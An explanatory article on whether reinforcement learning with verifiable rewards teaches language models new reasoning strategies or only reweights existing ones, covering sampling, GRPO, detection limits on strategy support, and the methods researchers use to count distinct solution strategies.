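# Estimating whether reinforcement learning gives language models new reasoning strategies or only reweights old ones

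## How reinforcement learning changes what a language model writes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model produces several answers to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers like the right ones more probable. Models do much better at mathematics and programming after this training. Researchers disagree about whether it gives models new strategies or only changes how often they use strategies they already had. A strategy here is the main idea a solution uses to reach its answer, regardless of wording, notation or arithmetic.

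Both sides argue from large samples of model output, so it helps to know first what sampling from a model involves.

### Sampling from a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a response, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until a token that marks the end comes up. The probability of a whole response y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

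P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A language model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Running it a hundred times on the same problem draws a hundred responses from that distribution. Some will be right and some wrong, and the right ones may use different strategies.

Two settings change the distribution before the program draws a token. The first is temperature. The model computes a score u for each token, and the program turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(u/t), where t is the temperature. At t = 1 these are the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour tokens that were already likely, and as t approaches 0 the program always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The second setting is top-p truncation, or nucleus sampling. The program keeps the smallest set of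 tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the other probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed this in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because there are tens of thousands of improbable tokens, and together they come up often enough to derail a text.

If a model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, a temperature of 0.6 changes these to about 0.73, 0.23 and 0.04. The first two now total more than 0.95, so a top-p of 0.95 removes the third, and the final probabilities are about 0.76, 0.24 and zero. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the study that opened the present dispute, used these settings. The third token originally had a one-in-ten chance but can no longer appear at that point, so if an unusual strategy began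 with it, no number of samples would produce a solution that starts that way.

Without truncation, every token has some positive probability, and so does every finite response. Yue and colleagues concede that even drawing tokens uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution, after an astronomical number of attempts. Claims about what a model "cannot" do therefore need to specify how many samples it was allowed.

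### Where the probabilities come from

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows. It trains the model on pairs of prompts and finished responses, raising the probability of each response token by token. When a stronger model generated the responses, the process is called distillation. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller models by fine-tuning them on 800,000 samples, mainly so that they could train on complete solutions of a kind they might never have produced.

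A distilled model could learn a new strategy from its teacher's outputs. The source of a new strategy is less clear in RLVR, because the model trains on its own samples and only the problems and the grades come from outside.

In this dispute, the base model is the language model before the reinforcement learning under study. It is not always purely pretrained. For one of their programming comparisons, Yue and colleagues started from a model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1. A strategy that such a base model "already had" may have come from a teacher model that learned it through reinforcement learning.

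### One training step

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier reinforcement learning on language models typically relied on a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. The most common training algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses another network, typically about as large as the language model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

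The settings in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) give a concrete case. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand. In each step the program took 32 questions and sampled 16 answers to each, at temperature 1. A checker compared the final answers with the known ones, or ran test cases where the answer was a piece of code. Leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting, each answer got a reward r of 1 or 0. The program then computed an advantage for every answer in the group:

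A = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one has −0.58. The update changes the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Two terms in the objective limit this change. Clipping removes the gain from moving an answer's probability beyond a set range in a single round, and a penalty grows as the model moves further from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep R1-Zero close to the model it started from. Training ran for 10,400 steps and used about 5.3 million sampled answers.

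The advantage depends heavily on how many answers in the group are right:

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Standard deviation of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | none present | 0 |

A single right answer in a group of wrong ones gets a large push. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation (last column) is exactly the factor that scales the update from the group's wrong answers towards its right ones. The factor is largest when half the answers are right and zero when all are right or all are wrong.

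The top row of the table is the one relevant to new strategies. When every answer in the group is wrong, every answer's score equals the group average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. This failure, which *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) describes in detail, is normal for hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 85% of groups of 16 contain no right answer. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts, 98% of groups contain none.

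The algorithm can only reward successes that the model already produces, which is a good reason to expect reweighting but not a proof. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so practice on easier problems can raise the chance of a first success on a harder one. Researchers can also change the algorithm. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* studies a variant that gives every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of how the other answers in the sampled group scored. When the whole group is wrong, training makes those answers less likely, which on average raises the chance of at least one success in the next group, although the model still has no example of a correct answer to learn from.

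### Two strategies for one equation

One strategy for solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0 is to find two numbers that add up to 5 and multiply to 6, which are 2 and 3, and rewrite the equation as (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0. Another is to put the coefficients into the quadratic formula, which gives x = (5 ± √(25 − 24)) / 2, so x is again 2 or 3. The checker grades only the final answer, so it gives both strategies the same reward.

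Suppose a base model solves x² − 5x + 6 = 0 by factoring in 70 of 100 samples and by using the quadratic formula in the other 30. The training problems include equations like x² − 3x − 1 = 0, whose solutions are (3 ± √13) / 2. Looking for whole-number factors fails on these equations and the formula works, so GRPO makes the formula more probable. Some of that shift will probably carry over to x² − 5x + 6 = 0, where the model might use the formula in 95 of 100 samples after training. Its accuracy across the whole set of problems has risen, but it has learned no new strategy. This is reweighting, which researchers also call sharpening because a strategy the model already had became more probable at the expense of another.

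If the trained model started completing the square, writing (x − 5/2)² = 1/4, and none of 10,000 samples from the base model did so, that would be expansion at that sampling budget.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a real case of the first pattern. The experimenters fine-tuned a model on solutions that reasoned either forward or backward, with the direction chosen at random for each problem. The resulting model also chose at random, so it often picked a direction that suited the problem badly. Reinforcement learning quickly taught it to choose the direction that suited each problem better. The model already knew both strategies, but the study also found that training improved how well models carried out backward reasoning, a gain that neither "new strategy" nor "reweighting" describes very well.

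### What each hypothesis predicts

If RLVR only reweights strategies the base model already has, a large enough sample of the base model's answers should include the strategies the trained model uses and solve the problems it solves. The trained model's lead should shrink as both models get more attempts. The base model could even overtake it, because training may have lowered the probability of the only strategies that work on certain problems.

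If reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) expands what a model can do, the trained model should solve some problems that the base model doesn't solve even with far more samples. Its correct solutions should also include strategies that don't appear in a large sample of the base model's outputs.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a small test whose result fits the reweighting hypothesis. The test used 29 grade-school word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong under greedy decoding before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The base model solved every one of them within 64 samples. This is limited support, since greedy decoding is a single attempt and the base model already succeeded in about 23% of individual samples on these problems. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide evidence for new strategies in *How New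 Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a model to simplify Boolean circuits, and within 16 attempts it found valid shortcuts that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. This result is also open to dispute, because the starting model did sometimes produce the shortcuts.

### How the dispute arose

*DeepSeekMath*, the February 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, compared DeepSeek's mathematics model before and after reinforcement learning, with many samples per problem. After training, the majority answer was correct more often, but the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples did not rise. The paper concludes that the improvement seemed to come from bringing correct responses to the top, and not from "the enhancement of fundamental capabilities." Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) trace the debate back to this observation.

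DeepSeek's results, published in January 2025, attracted much more notice. The revised text of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. The responses grew longer and included more checks of earlier steps and more attempts at alternative approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. DeepSeek took this as evidence that a model with the right incentives "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies."

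Parts of the same paper are also consistent with reinforcement learning only reweighting old strategies. The pretraining data held a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek says this lets the base model generate plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning can pick out the good ones. Some web pages in the data also contained answers by OpenAI's models, which raised the concern that the model had copied its reasoning from them. To address this, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train an older 7-billion-parameter model, released before the first public reasoning model. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the conventionally fine-tuned version, which makes copying from reasoning models an unlikely explanation. The result doesn't show that the strategies were absent before reinforcement learning, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies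 that found backtracking and verification in base models.

In April 2025 Yue and colleagues put the question directly and tested it across several model families, with the finding that base models caught up with their trained versions, and then overtook them, once both had enough attempts. Their standard for a real discovery was move 37 of AlphaGo, the Go program, which they described in a conference talk as a strategy the program found on its own. They offered reasons why language models might not get that far: the space of possible responses is vastly larger than that of Go, and pretraining steers the search towards what is already familiar. (The comparison is a little unfair, as the AlphaGo that played move 37 had itself begun by learning from human games.)

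Later studies reported contrary results, many of them from longer training or from rewards designed to favour improbable correct answers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed both sets of results and found that each tends to appear under identifiable conditions. In October 2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still described the question as debated.

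### Why the answer matters

Sampling from a model takes less compute than training it with reinforcement learning. If training only reweights strategies the base model already has, a developer can sample that model heavily to see in advance what training could bring out. A strategy that never appears in the samples would have to come from somewhere else, such as more pretraining or distillation from a stronger model. But if training also adds new strategies, a developer who relies on the samples will fail to anticipate some of what the trained model does.

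Evidence suggests that such surveys are useful. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models and looked for measurements that would predict accuracy after reinforcement learning. In one series, ordinary accuracy before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in the final result. The model's loss on held-out reasoning examples and its pass@k at large k were much better predictors. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over a benchmark. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) likewise found that base models with higher pass@k generally had higher pass@k after training.

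Neither result decides between the hypotheses. When a base model solves more problems, GRPO gets fewer groups in which every answer is wrong, so it has more to learn from, whether it then reweights old strategies or builds new ones. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* also found that the effect of reinforcement learning depended on the training that came before it, so its experiments did not support one answer for every training pipeline. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy and lowered pass@32, which is the pattern of sharpening.

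## What would count as a new strategy

A strategy is new only if the base model lacked it. Language models give every finite text a positive probability, both before and after reinforcement learning, because the softmax, the function that turns token scores into probabilities, produces only positive numbers. So if lacking a strategy meant giving it a probability of zero, no strategy would count as new.

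The strict support of a model is the set of responses with a probability above zero. For a softmax model, this set includes every response, so training can't enlarge it. In an early version of *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) proved that RLVR never reaches a response whose probability under the base model is zero. This is true, but it has no consequences for softmax models. In the current version, they acknowledge this limitation and instead examine whether correct answers are probable enough to turn up in practice.

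### Zeros that come from the decoder

The decoder, the program that draws tokens from the model's probabilities, can reduce a strategy's probability to exactly zero if it truncates. If a strategy always opens with a token that has a 4% chance, it appears about 40 times in 1,000 samples without truncation. If top-p truncation removes that token, the strategy never appears, even in a million samples. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* uses a top-p of 0.95, as Yue and colleagues do.

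Truncation can also interfere with training. *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that truncating while sampling training answers prevents the model from using any strategy that needs an excluded token, so that strategy can never earn a reward. The paper's own experiments did not use truncation.

The prompt also matters, because a strategy that is rare under one prompt can be easy to obtain under another. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, grouped a base model's solutions by their internal representations and found five strategies that a written instruction reliably brought out. With the ordinary prompt, the model mostly stuck to one strategy per problem. When a first group of samples contained no right answer, asking for the best alternative strategy solved substantially more problems than drawing the same number of extra samples.

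### How much a sample can rule out

If the prompt and decoder are fixed and each sample has probability p of using a certain strategy, the probability that none of n independent samples uses it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, a strategy with p = 0.1 is absent from a set of 16 independent samples 18.5% of the time.

To find the largest p that is still compatible with seeing nothing, set the chance of missing it to 5% and solve:

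(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Samples, none with the strategy | p could still be as high as (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |

For large n, the limit is close to 3/n. The 95% refers to the procedure, meaning that a strategy whose probability is at or above the limit would have appeared at least once in at least 95% of such samples.

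### Effective support

A model's effective support is the set of strategies whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold under a stated prompt and decoder. The detection limit is a natural threshold. At 1,024 samples it is 0.29%, so a strategy with a probability of 0.01% is outside the effective support.

The threshold has to apply to whole classes of responses, such as all correct ones or all that use induction. Wu and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote about 10,400 tokens per answer, with an average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.44 per token. At those averages, a typical answer has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so no sample of realistic size would contain the same text twice.

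*SAGE* (2026) proposes a training method for reaching rarer solutions but still defines support over single responses. It cites a theorem to conclude that conventional RLVR is "fundamentally incapable" of expanding support beyond a threshold. The early version of *The Invisible Leash?* contains a theorem of the same name, but the proof has a gap. The proof bounds a response's probability after K updates by its starting probability times e^(2ηTK), where T is the response's length and η is the step size, and treats this factor as negligible because it is finite. With 1,000 updates, 5,000 tokens and a step size of 0.001, the factor is e^10,000, which is too large for the bound to limit growth in practice. *The Invisible Leash?* also reports some questions that only the trained model solved.

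### Four outcomes for each question

Wu and colleagues give the base model and the trained model the same number of attempts at each question and record whether each succeeds at least once. They call the questions a model solves in such a test its empirical support. Every question then has one of four outcomes:

| | Trained model solves it | Trained model never solves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model solves it** | preservation (P) | shrinkage (S) |
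| **Base model never solves it** | expansion (E) | out of support (O) |

P / (P + S) is the share of the base model's successes that survive training, and E / (P + E) is the share of the trained model's successes that are new. The second share will be low when the base model already solves nearly everything. Comparing the models question by question also reveals changes that comparing totals would miss. In one comparison, each model solved 12 questions, but only 10 were the same.

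Chance alone can produce expansion and shrinkage. If two identical models each solve a question once in 1,024 attempts on average, and each gets 1,024 attempts, each has a 63% chance of at least one success. The outcome will be preservation 40% of the time, expansion 23%, shrinkage 23% and out of support 14%. A few newly solved questions are therefore weak evidence unless they clearly outnumber the losses or repeated sampling gives the same result.

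These outcomes classify questions by which models solve them, which doesn't show whether the trained model uses a new strategy. If both models solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 but only the trained one completes the square, the question counts as preservation even though the strategy is new at that budget. A question can also count as expansion because the trained model makes fewer mistakes with a method the base model already tried.

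### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

A correct solution needs a strategy that can work and steps without serious mistakes. For a problem x and strategies s, the chance of success is a sum over strategies:

P(correct | x) = Σ P(s | x) × P(correct | x, s)

The first factor describes choosing a strategy, and the second describes executing it. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, build the same split into a model in which a "router" picks the strategy and a "generator" writes the solution. Together they should reproduce the base model's distribution of responses. *From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) calls the second factor the strategy's utility, and defines a strategy as an outline of tools, intermediate targets and their order, without the detailed computation or the final answer.

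An old strategy can look new if we confuse how often a model tries it with how often those attempts succeed. Suppose a base model tries induction in 2% of its solutions and gets 1% of those right. Among 1,024 solutions, about 20 will use induction, but there is an 82% chance that none of those is correct. If training raises the success rate of these attempts to 50% without changing how often the model makes them, correct inductions go from one in 5,000 solutions to one in 100. Anyone who counted strategies only among correct solutions would probably report induction as a new strategy.

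*Select and Improve* isolated execution by fine-tuning a model on backward reasoning only, so that it had no second strategy to switch to. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems where the starting number is unknown. In the model that could reason both forward and backward, the choice between them settled within about 40 training steps, and execution kept improving well after that.

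In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) graded planning and execution separately on ordinary mathematics problems. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem and had GPT-4.1-mini check whether each solution contained every essential step of a reference solution, and then whether it carried the steps out correctly. GRPO improved execution at every model size and had a smaller effect on planning. The planning grade relies on a single reference solution, so a valid but different approach could fail. Qin and colleagues accept this because most problems at this level have essentially one approach, but for the same reason their test had little chance of detecting a new strategy.

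A token-swapping experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* suggests a larger role for choosing an approach. The base model wrote the solutions, but wherever its most probable token differed from the trained model's, the program inserted the trained model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the accuracy that training had added on AIME problems. The base model could evidently do most of the work once the trained model had made certain decisions. But the swaps amount to about 250 tokens in a typical solution, and some of them may have corrected a calculation instead of choosing an approach.

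### Four ways a strategy can gain ground

The least controversial change is a common strategy becoming more common, as when a model goes from using the quadratic formula in 30 of 100 samples to using it in 95. Just 16 samples from the base model would almost certainly include at least one that uses the formula. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) found this kind of change in the first few tokens of responses, where RLVR mainly reranked openings already available to the base model.

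A rare strategy can also rise above the threshold, say from one sample in 2,000 to one in five. Whether this counts as expansion depends entirely on how many samples are drawn from the base model, because the strategy is missing from 99% of sets of 16 samples but appears about five times, on average, in a set of 10,000.

Some strategies may be too improbable to appear in any feasible number of samples. If a strategy had a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each of the 5.3 million answers of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, the expected number of appearances would be 0.005, so the reward would almost certainly never reinforce it directly. *rSIM* (2025) reports a possible example, in which two models with half a billion parameters, whose solutions contained no recognisable reasoning strategies such as self-reflection, gained little accuracy from reinforcement learning. But a strategy that never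 appears in the samples could have a probability far below the detection limit or just under it.

The remaining possibility is a new combination of old steps. Suppose a solution needs nine steps in sequence, and the base model takes the right one with probability 0.1 each time. The whole solution then has a probability of 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. If practice on other problems raises each step to 0.93, the whole solution's probability becomes 0.93⁹, about 52%. Every step was available beforehand, but nobody would ever have seen the complete solution. (Controlled experiments disagree about when reinforcement learning produces such combinations.)

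### A hard example

Wu and colleagues compared a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ProRL, a version of it that had gone through prolonged reinforcement learning. One set of puzzles concerned dice and had fractions as answers. The table gives the share of puzzles each model solved at least once:

| Attempts per puzzle | Base model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 18% |
| 4 | 0% | 82% |
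| 32 | 10% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 48% | 100% |
| 8,192 | 100% | 100% |

For the same models and puzzles, 82% of the puzzles count as expansion with four attempts, 52% with 1,024, and none with 8,192, when they all count as preservation.

Even with 8,192 attempts, it remains unclear whether ProRL has a new strategy for dice puzzles. The base model's rare successes might come from ProRL's method with fewer mistakes than usual, a clumsier method, or a lucky guess at the fraction. Wu and colleagues warn that a checker that looks only at final answers may accept faulty reasoning, and that even infrequent errors of this kind matter when a model gets many attempts. ProRL's training had also covered dice puzzles and the expected answer format, while the base model often wrote fractions in a different notation that the experimenters had to convert before grading. Settling the question would require reading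 the correct solutions from both models.

### From one in a billion to one in two

If training raises a strategy's probability from one in a billion to one in two, there is a good case against calling the strategy new. One in a billion is far above chance. Drawing tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000 produces any particular 20-token solution with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A base model that reaches the strategy once in a billion samples must already contain most of what the strategy requires. A threshold based on sampling also depends on the researcher's computing budget, even though the model itself is unchanged. And as Cui and colleagues found, a different instruction may bring out a strategy that ordinary sampling rarely produces.

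One reason to call the strategy new is that nobody could practically have obtained it from the base model. A 95% chance of seeing it once would take three billion samples, and somebody would still have to recognise it among them. If any positive probability counted as having a strategy, a network with random weights would already have every strategy, and even pretraining would add no new ones. Tiny probabilities may also be unreliable. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) treats cutting off improbable words as a way to recover the true distribution behind the training text, which implies that some of the probability the model assigns to those words is error.

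The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close a problem lies to the limit of the base model's ability. This doesn't settle whether to call a strategy "new", which depends on the purpose of the label. A developer who draws 10,000 samples from a base model is very unlikely to see a one-in-a-billion strategy, so for that developer it is new. But if the base model supplied all nine steps, "new" leaves out too much to explain where the ability came from. Abdulsalam and colleagues include both facts when they describe their circuit-simplifying model. They say the base model provides "weak procedural ingredients", which reinforcement learning builds into reliable strategies.

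## Deciding when two solutions use the same strategy

To count strategies, we first have to sort solutions into kinds. Suppose the problem is to find the length of CD in a triangle ABC with AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15, where the bisector of angle C meets AB at D.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) print six correct solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base, a base model from Alibaba, in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* All six begin with the angle bisector theorem, which gives AD/DB = 15/12, so AD = 5 and DB = 4. Four then put the side lengths into a standard formula for an angle bisector's length. One uses Stewart's theorem, which relates the sides of a triangle to a line drawn from one corner, and one uses the law of cosines. All six reach CD = √160 = 4√10.

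Sorting by the theorem that produces CD gives three strategies. But the bisector formula follows from Stewart's theorem, which in turn follows from the law of cosines, so a reader could fairly say that all six share one idea: split AB, then apply a known length relation. (None of the six takes the shortest way. The angle at B is a right angle, so CD² = 12² + 4² = 160.)

### A definition, and whether people can apply it

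Lee and colleagues define an approach for correct solutions to the same problem. Two solutions take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the structural set-up, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
- the viewpoint, such as coordinates or classical geometry

This is close to what "strategy" has meant so far, but "meaningfully" leaves much open to interpretation, so they tested whether people apply the definition the same way.

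The test used 80 pairs of correct, model-written solutions to 20 competition problems from the MATH dataset. For each problem, the experimenters picked two pairs they thought shared an approach and two they thought did not. Seventeen graduate students labelled the pairs, with two independent labels per pair. The two labels matched on 64 pairs, or 80%.

People who flipped coins would have matched on about half. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

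κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With chance agreement at 50%, 80% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.6. Agreement varied widely by subject, from 91% in intermediate algebra to only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, where kappa was about one third. In those two subjects, educated readers using the same definition often disagree about whether a strategy is different, and their level of agreement limits how certain any automatic method can be about what people would call different.

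### Why word overlap and embedding distance fail

The easiest way to compare solutions is to measure how different their texts are. Bigram distance is the share of two-word sequences that two texts don't have in common. Cosine distance compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. Lee and colleagues checked both measures against the human labels and found two reasons they go wrong.

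One difficulty is shared scaffolding, the material that most correct solutions to a problem contain whatever their approach. In the triangle problem, it includes the side lengths and the whole calculation of AD and DB. Scaffolding was measured as the share of correct solutions to a problem that also contain a given word, averaged over the words in a solution. The median across problems was 61%. On problems above the median, both distance measures were much worse at separating different approaches, because only a small part of the text differed.

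The other reason is paraphrase. The experimenters reworded solutions without changing the approach, for instance by rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0. These local changes left solutions with the same approach further apart than original solutions that used different approaches.

A larger test added other measures, including the share of distinct equations and a method that has a language model break solutions into steps before comparing embeddings. The task was to identify which of two sets of four solutions covered more approaches. The measures did well when one set had a single approach and the other had two, but much worse at two against three or three against four. The step-based method was no better than counting bigrams at telling pairs of solutions apart.

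Surface measures are a serious problem when comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning, because training also changes how the model writes. These measures could rise or fall without any change in the model's strategies.

### Using a language model as the judge

A judge that compares solutions by approach can find variety only in problems that can be solved in more than one way, so Lee and colleagues selected their problems first. They removed very easy and very hard problems, then had GPT-5.2 propose four approaches to each of the rest. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, tried each approach eight times, and they kept the approach if at least one attempt reached the right answer. GPT-5.2 then judged which of the remaining approaches were distinct, and they kept the problems with at least three distinct approaches.

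About a third of the MATH training problems passed, and 469 of those became the evaluation set. Only 9 of 1,319 grade-school word problems from GSM8K passed, compared with almost half of the problems in the harder OlympiadBench. A strategy count on a dataset like GSM8K would therefore stay near one regardless of how training changed the model.

The judge, GPT-5.2, groups correct solutions by approach, up to eight at a time. It then takes one representative from each group and groups the representatives, and each solution joins the final group of its representative. In early trials the judge split solutions into too many groups, treating a change of notation or an extra verification step as a new approach. The final prompt includes an instruction to merge whenever a difference is ambiguous, so the judge is more likely to undercount approaches than to overcount them.

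GPT-5.2 agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. On the 64 pairs where both annotators had agreed, it disagreed with them only twice. These figures imply that it matched the experimenters' ruling on just 6 of the 16 disputed pairs, which is no better than chance, so it is a reliable judge of clear cases but close to useless on borderline ones.

Lee and colleagues repeated the work with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. It also agreed with people on 85% of the pairs, but with a different pattern of errors. It matched people on 57 of the 64 clear pairs and, by the same subtraction, 11 of the 16 disputed ones. For one base model, changing the judge lowered the average number of approaches per 16 correct solutions from 2.30 to 2.13. Both judges found more approaches in the base model than in any of four versions trained with reinforcement learning, but the trained version with the highest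 count under GPT-5.2 had the lowest under Claude. Differences that both judges find are therefore believable, but the counts can't reliably rank models that score similarly.

The human test also covered only pairs of solutions, and sorting a larger set into strategies is harder. Sixty-four solutions form 2,016 pairs, and wrongly separating one solution from its group adds a strategy to the count. That strategy appears exactly once, and such strategies strongly affect estimates of how many others the sample missed. A judge that is good enough for measurement may also fail as a training reward, as Lee and colleagues found.

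### Describing each response before grouping

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, sort responses by route, the strategy a response uses to reach its final conclusion. They identify a route by how it represents the problem and by its main idea. Simplifying a problem algebraically and searching through every case are different routes, but doing the same search by hand or in code counts as one. Unlike an approach in the sense above, a route doesn't need a correct answer, because a program with a bug can still show its method. A response that gives only a final answer doesn't show one.

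They took 16 responses from a base model and 16 from its trained version for each of 240 questions, and labelled them in two stages:

1. GPT-5.6-Luna reads one response at a time, with answer values masked in the mathematics questions. It describes the strategy and copies out the passages that support the description.
2. The same model then receives only the descriptions, with those from both models mixed together, and groups them. It isn't told which model wrote a response or whether the answer was right.

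Hiding the model's identity matters because a judge told which solutions came after training might be more likely to treat them as new. Working from descriptions also removes most of the scaffolding and phrasing that distort surface measures. Grouping the two models' responses together makes it possible to check whether an approach used after training also appears in the base model's sample. Lee and colleagues sort each model's solutions separately, so they can compare how many approaches each model uses but not whether the approaches are the same.

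The description is the weak point because the grouping stage doesn't use the original response, so any mistake in the description carries over. Cheng and colleagues use another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to check both stages, then correct and recheck the labels that fail. This probably catches careless errors, but both models come from OpenAI and may distinguish strategies in the same way. The check also doesn't measure agreement with people.

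### Embedding clusters and keyword counts

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, go back to embeddings but calibrate them against human judgement. They remove the final answer from each solution, embed the rest, and repeatedly merge the closest groups of solutions until the average distance between groups passes a threshold. They use the same threshold for every problem, and set it before comparing training methods, using labelled examples that didn't reveal which method had produced each solution.

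Two mathematical annotators labelled 600 pairs of solutions as using the same or different strategies, with a kappa of 0.82. On separate held-out pairs, the clusters had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.84. If "same strategy" is the positive label, about one in eight pairs in the same cluster used different strategies, and the clusters separated about one in six pairs that used the same strategy.

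These figures look much better than the failures Lee and colleagues report for cosine distance. The two results may be compatible because the studies used different embedding models and problems. Lee and colleagues chose problems with several workable approaches, where the fine distinctions arise, while Fu and colleagues used problems from MATH500 that both of their trained models had solved at least eight times. Still, a single threshold is risky when scaffolding varies so much, because a distance that separates two strategies on one problem may reflect ordinary rewording on another.

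Keyword counts are simpler still. *rSIM* lists words for seven "strategies", such as self-reflection, decomposition and validation, and adds one to a strategy's count when a reasoning step contains a word from its list. "Analyze" is on the lists for self-reflection, decomposition and deep thinking, so one use can count towards all three. "Simplify" is a keyword for summarization and "choose" for prioritization, so "8 choose 3" could be counted as prioritization.

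Even with better lists, this would measure reasoning habits rather than solution ideas. Factoring a quadratic and using the quadratic formula would get the same score if both solutions ended with "check". In *rSIM*, the half-billion-parameter models that gained little from reinforcement learning had a strategy count of zero. That count is evidence about their vocabulary and perhaps their habits, but it doesn't show that they had no strategies in the sense used here.

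### A reference set coded by people

All these methods sort solutions that models produce. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, started instead with the solutions people had posted to 80 American competition problems on Art of Problem Solving, a website for mathematics students. Human coders sorted these into 217 strategy families, about 2.7 per problem. On 30 problems, two coders worked independently and agreed 93.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.865. These figures may slightly overstate agreement, because the coders' provisional labels had to be reconciled into a common list before anyone could compare them.

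The families are specific to each problem, since "casework" can mean different things in two problems. A solution's family depends on its decisive step. One problem asks for the smallest m such that m⁴ + 1 is divisible by p², where p is the smallest prime for which this is possible. Solvers first find that p = 17, then usually find the values of m for which 17 divides m⁴ + 1 and extend these solutions to 17² = 289. Two model solutions found the roots for 17 in different ways but extended them using the same theorem, Hensel's lemma, so they count as one strategy. A third solution used powers of 3 modulo 289 and counts as a different strategy.

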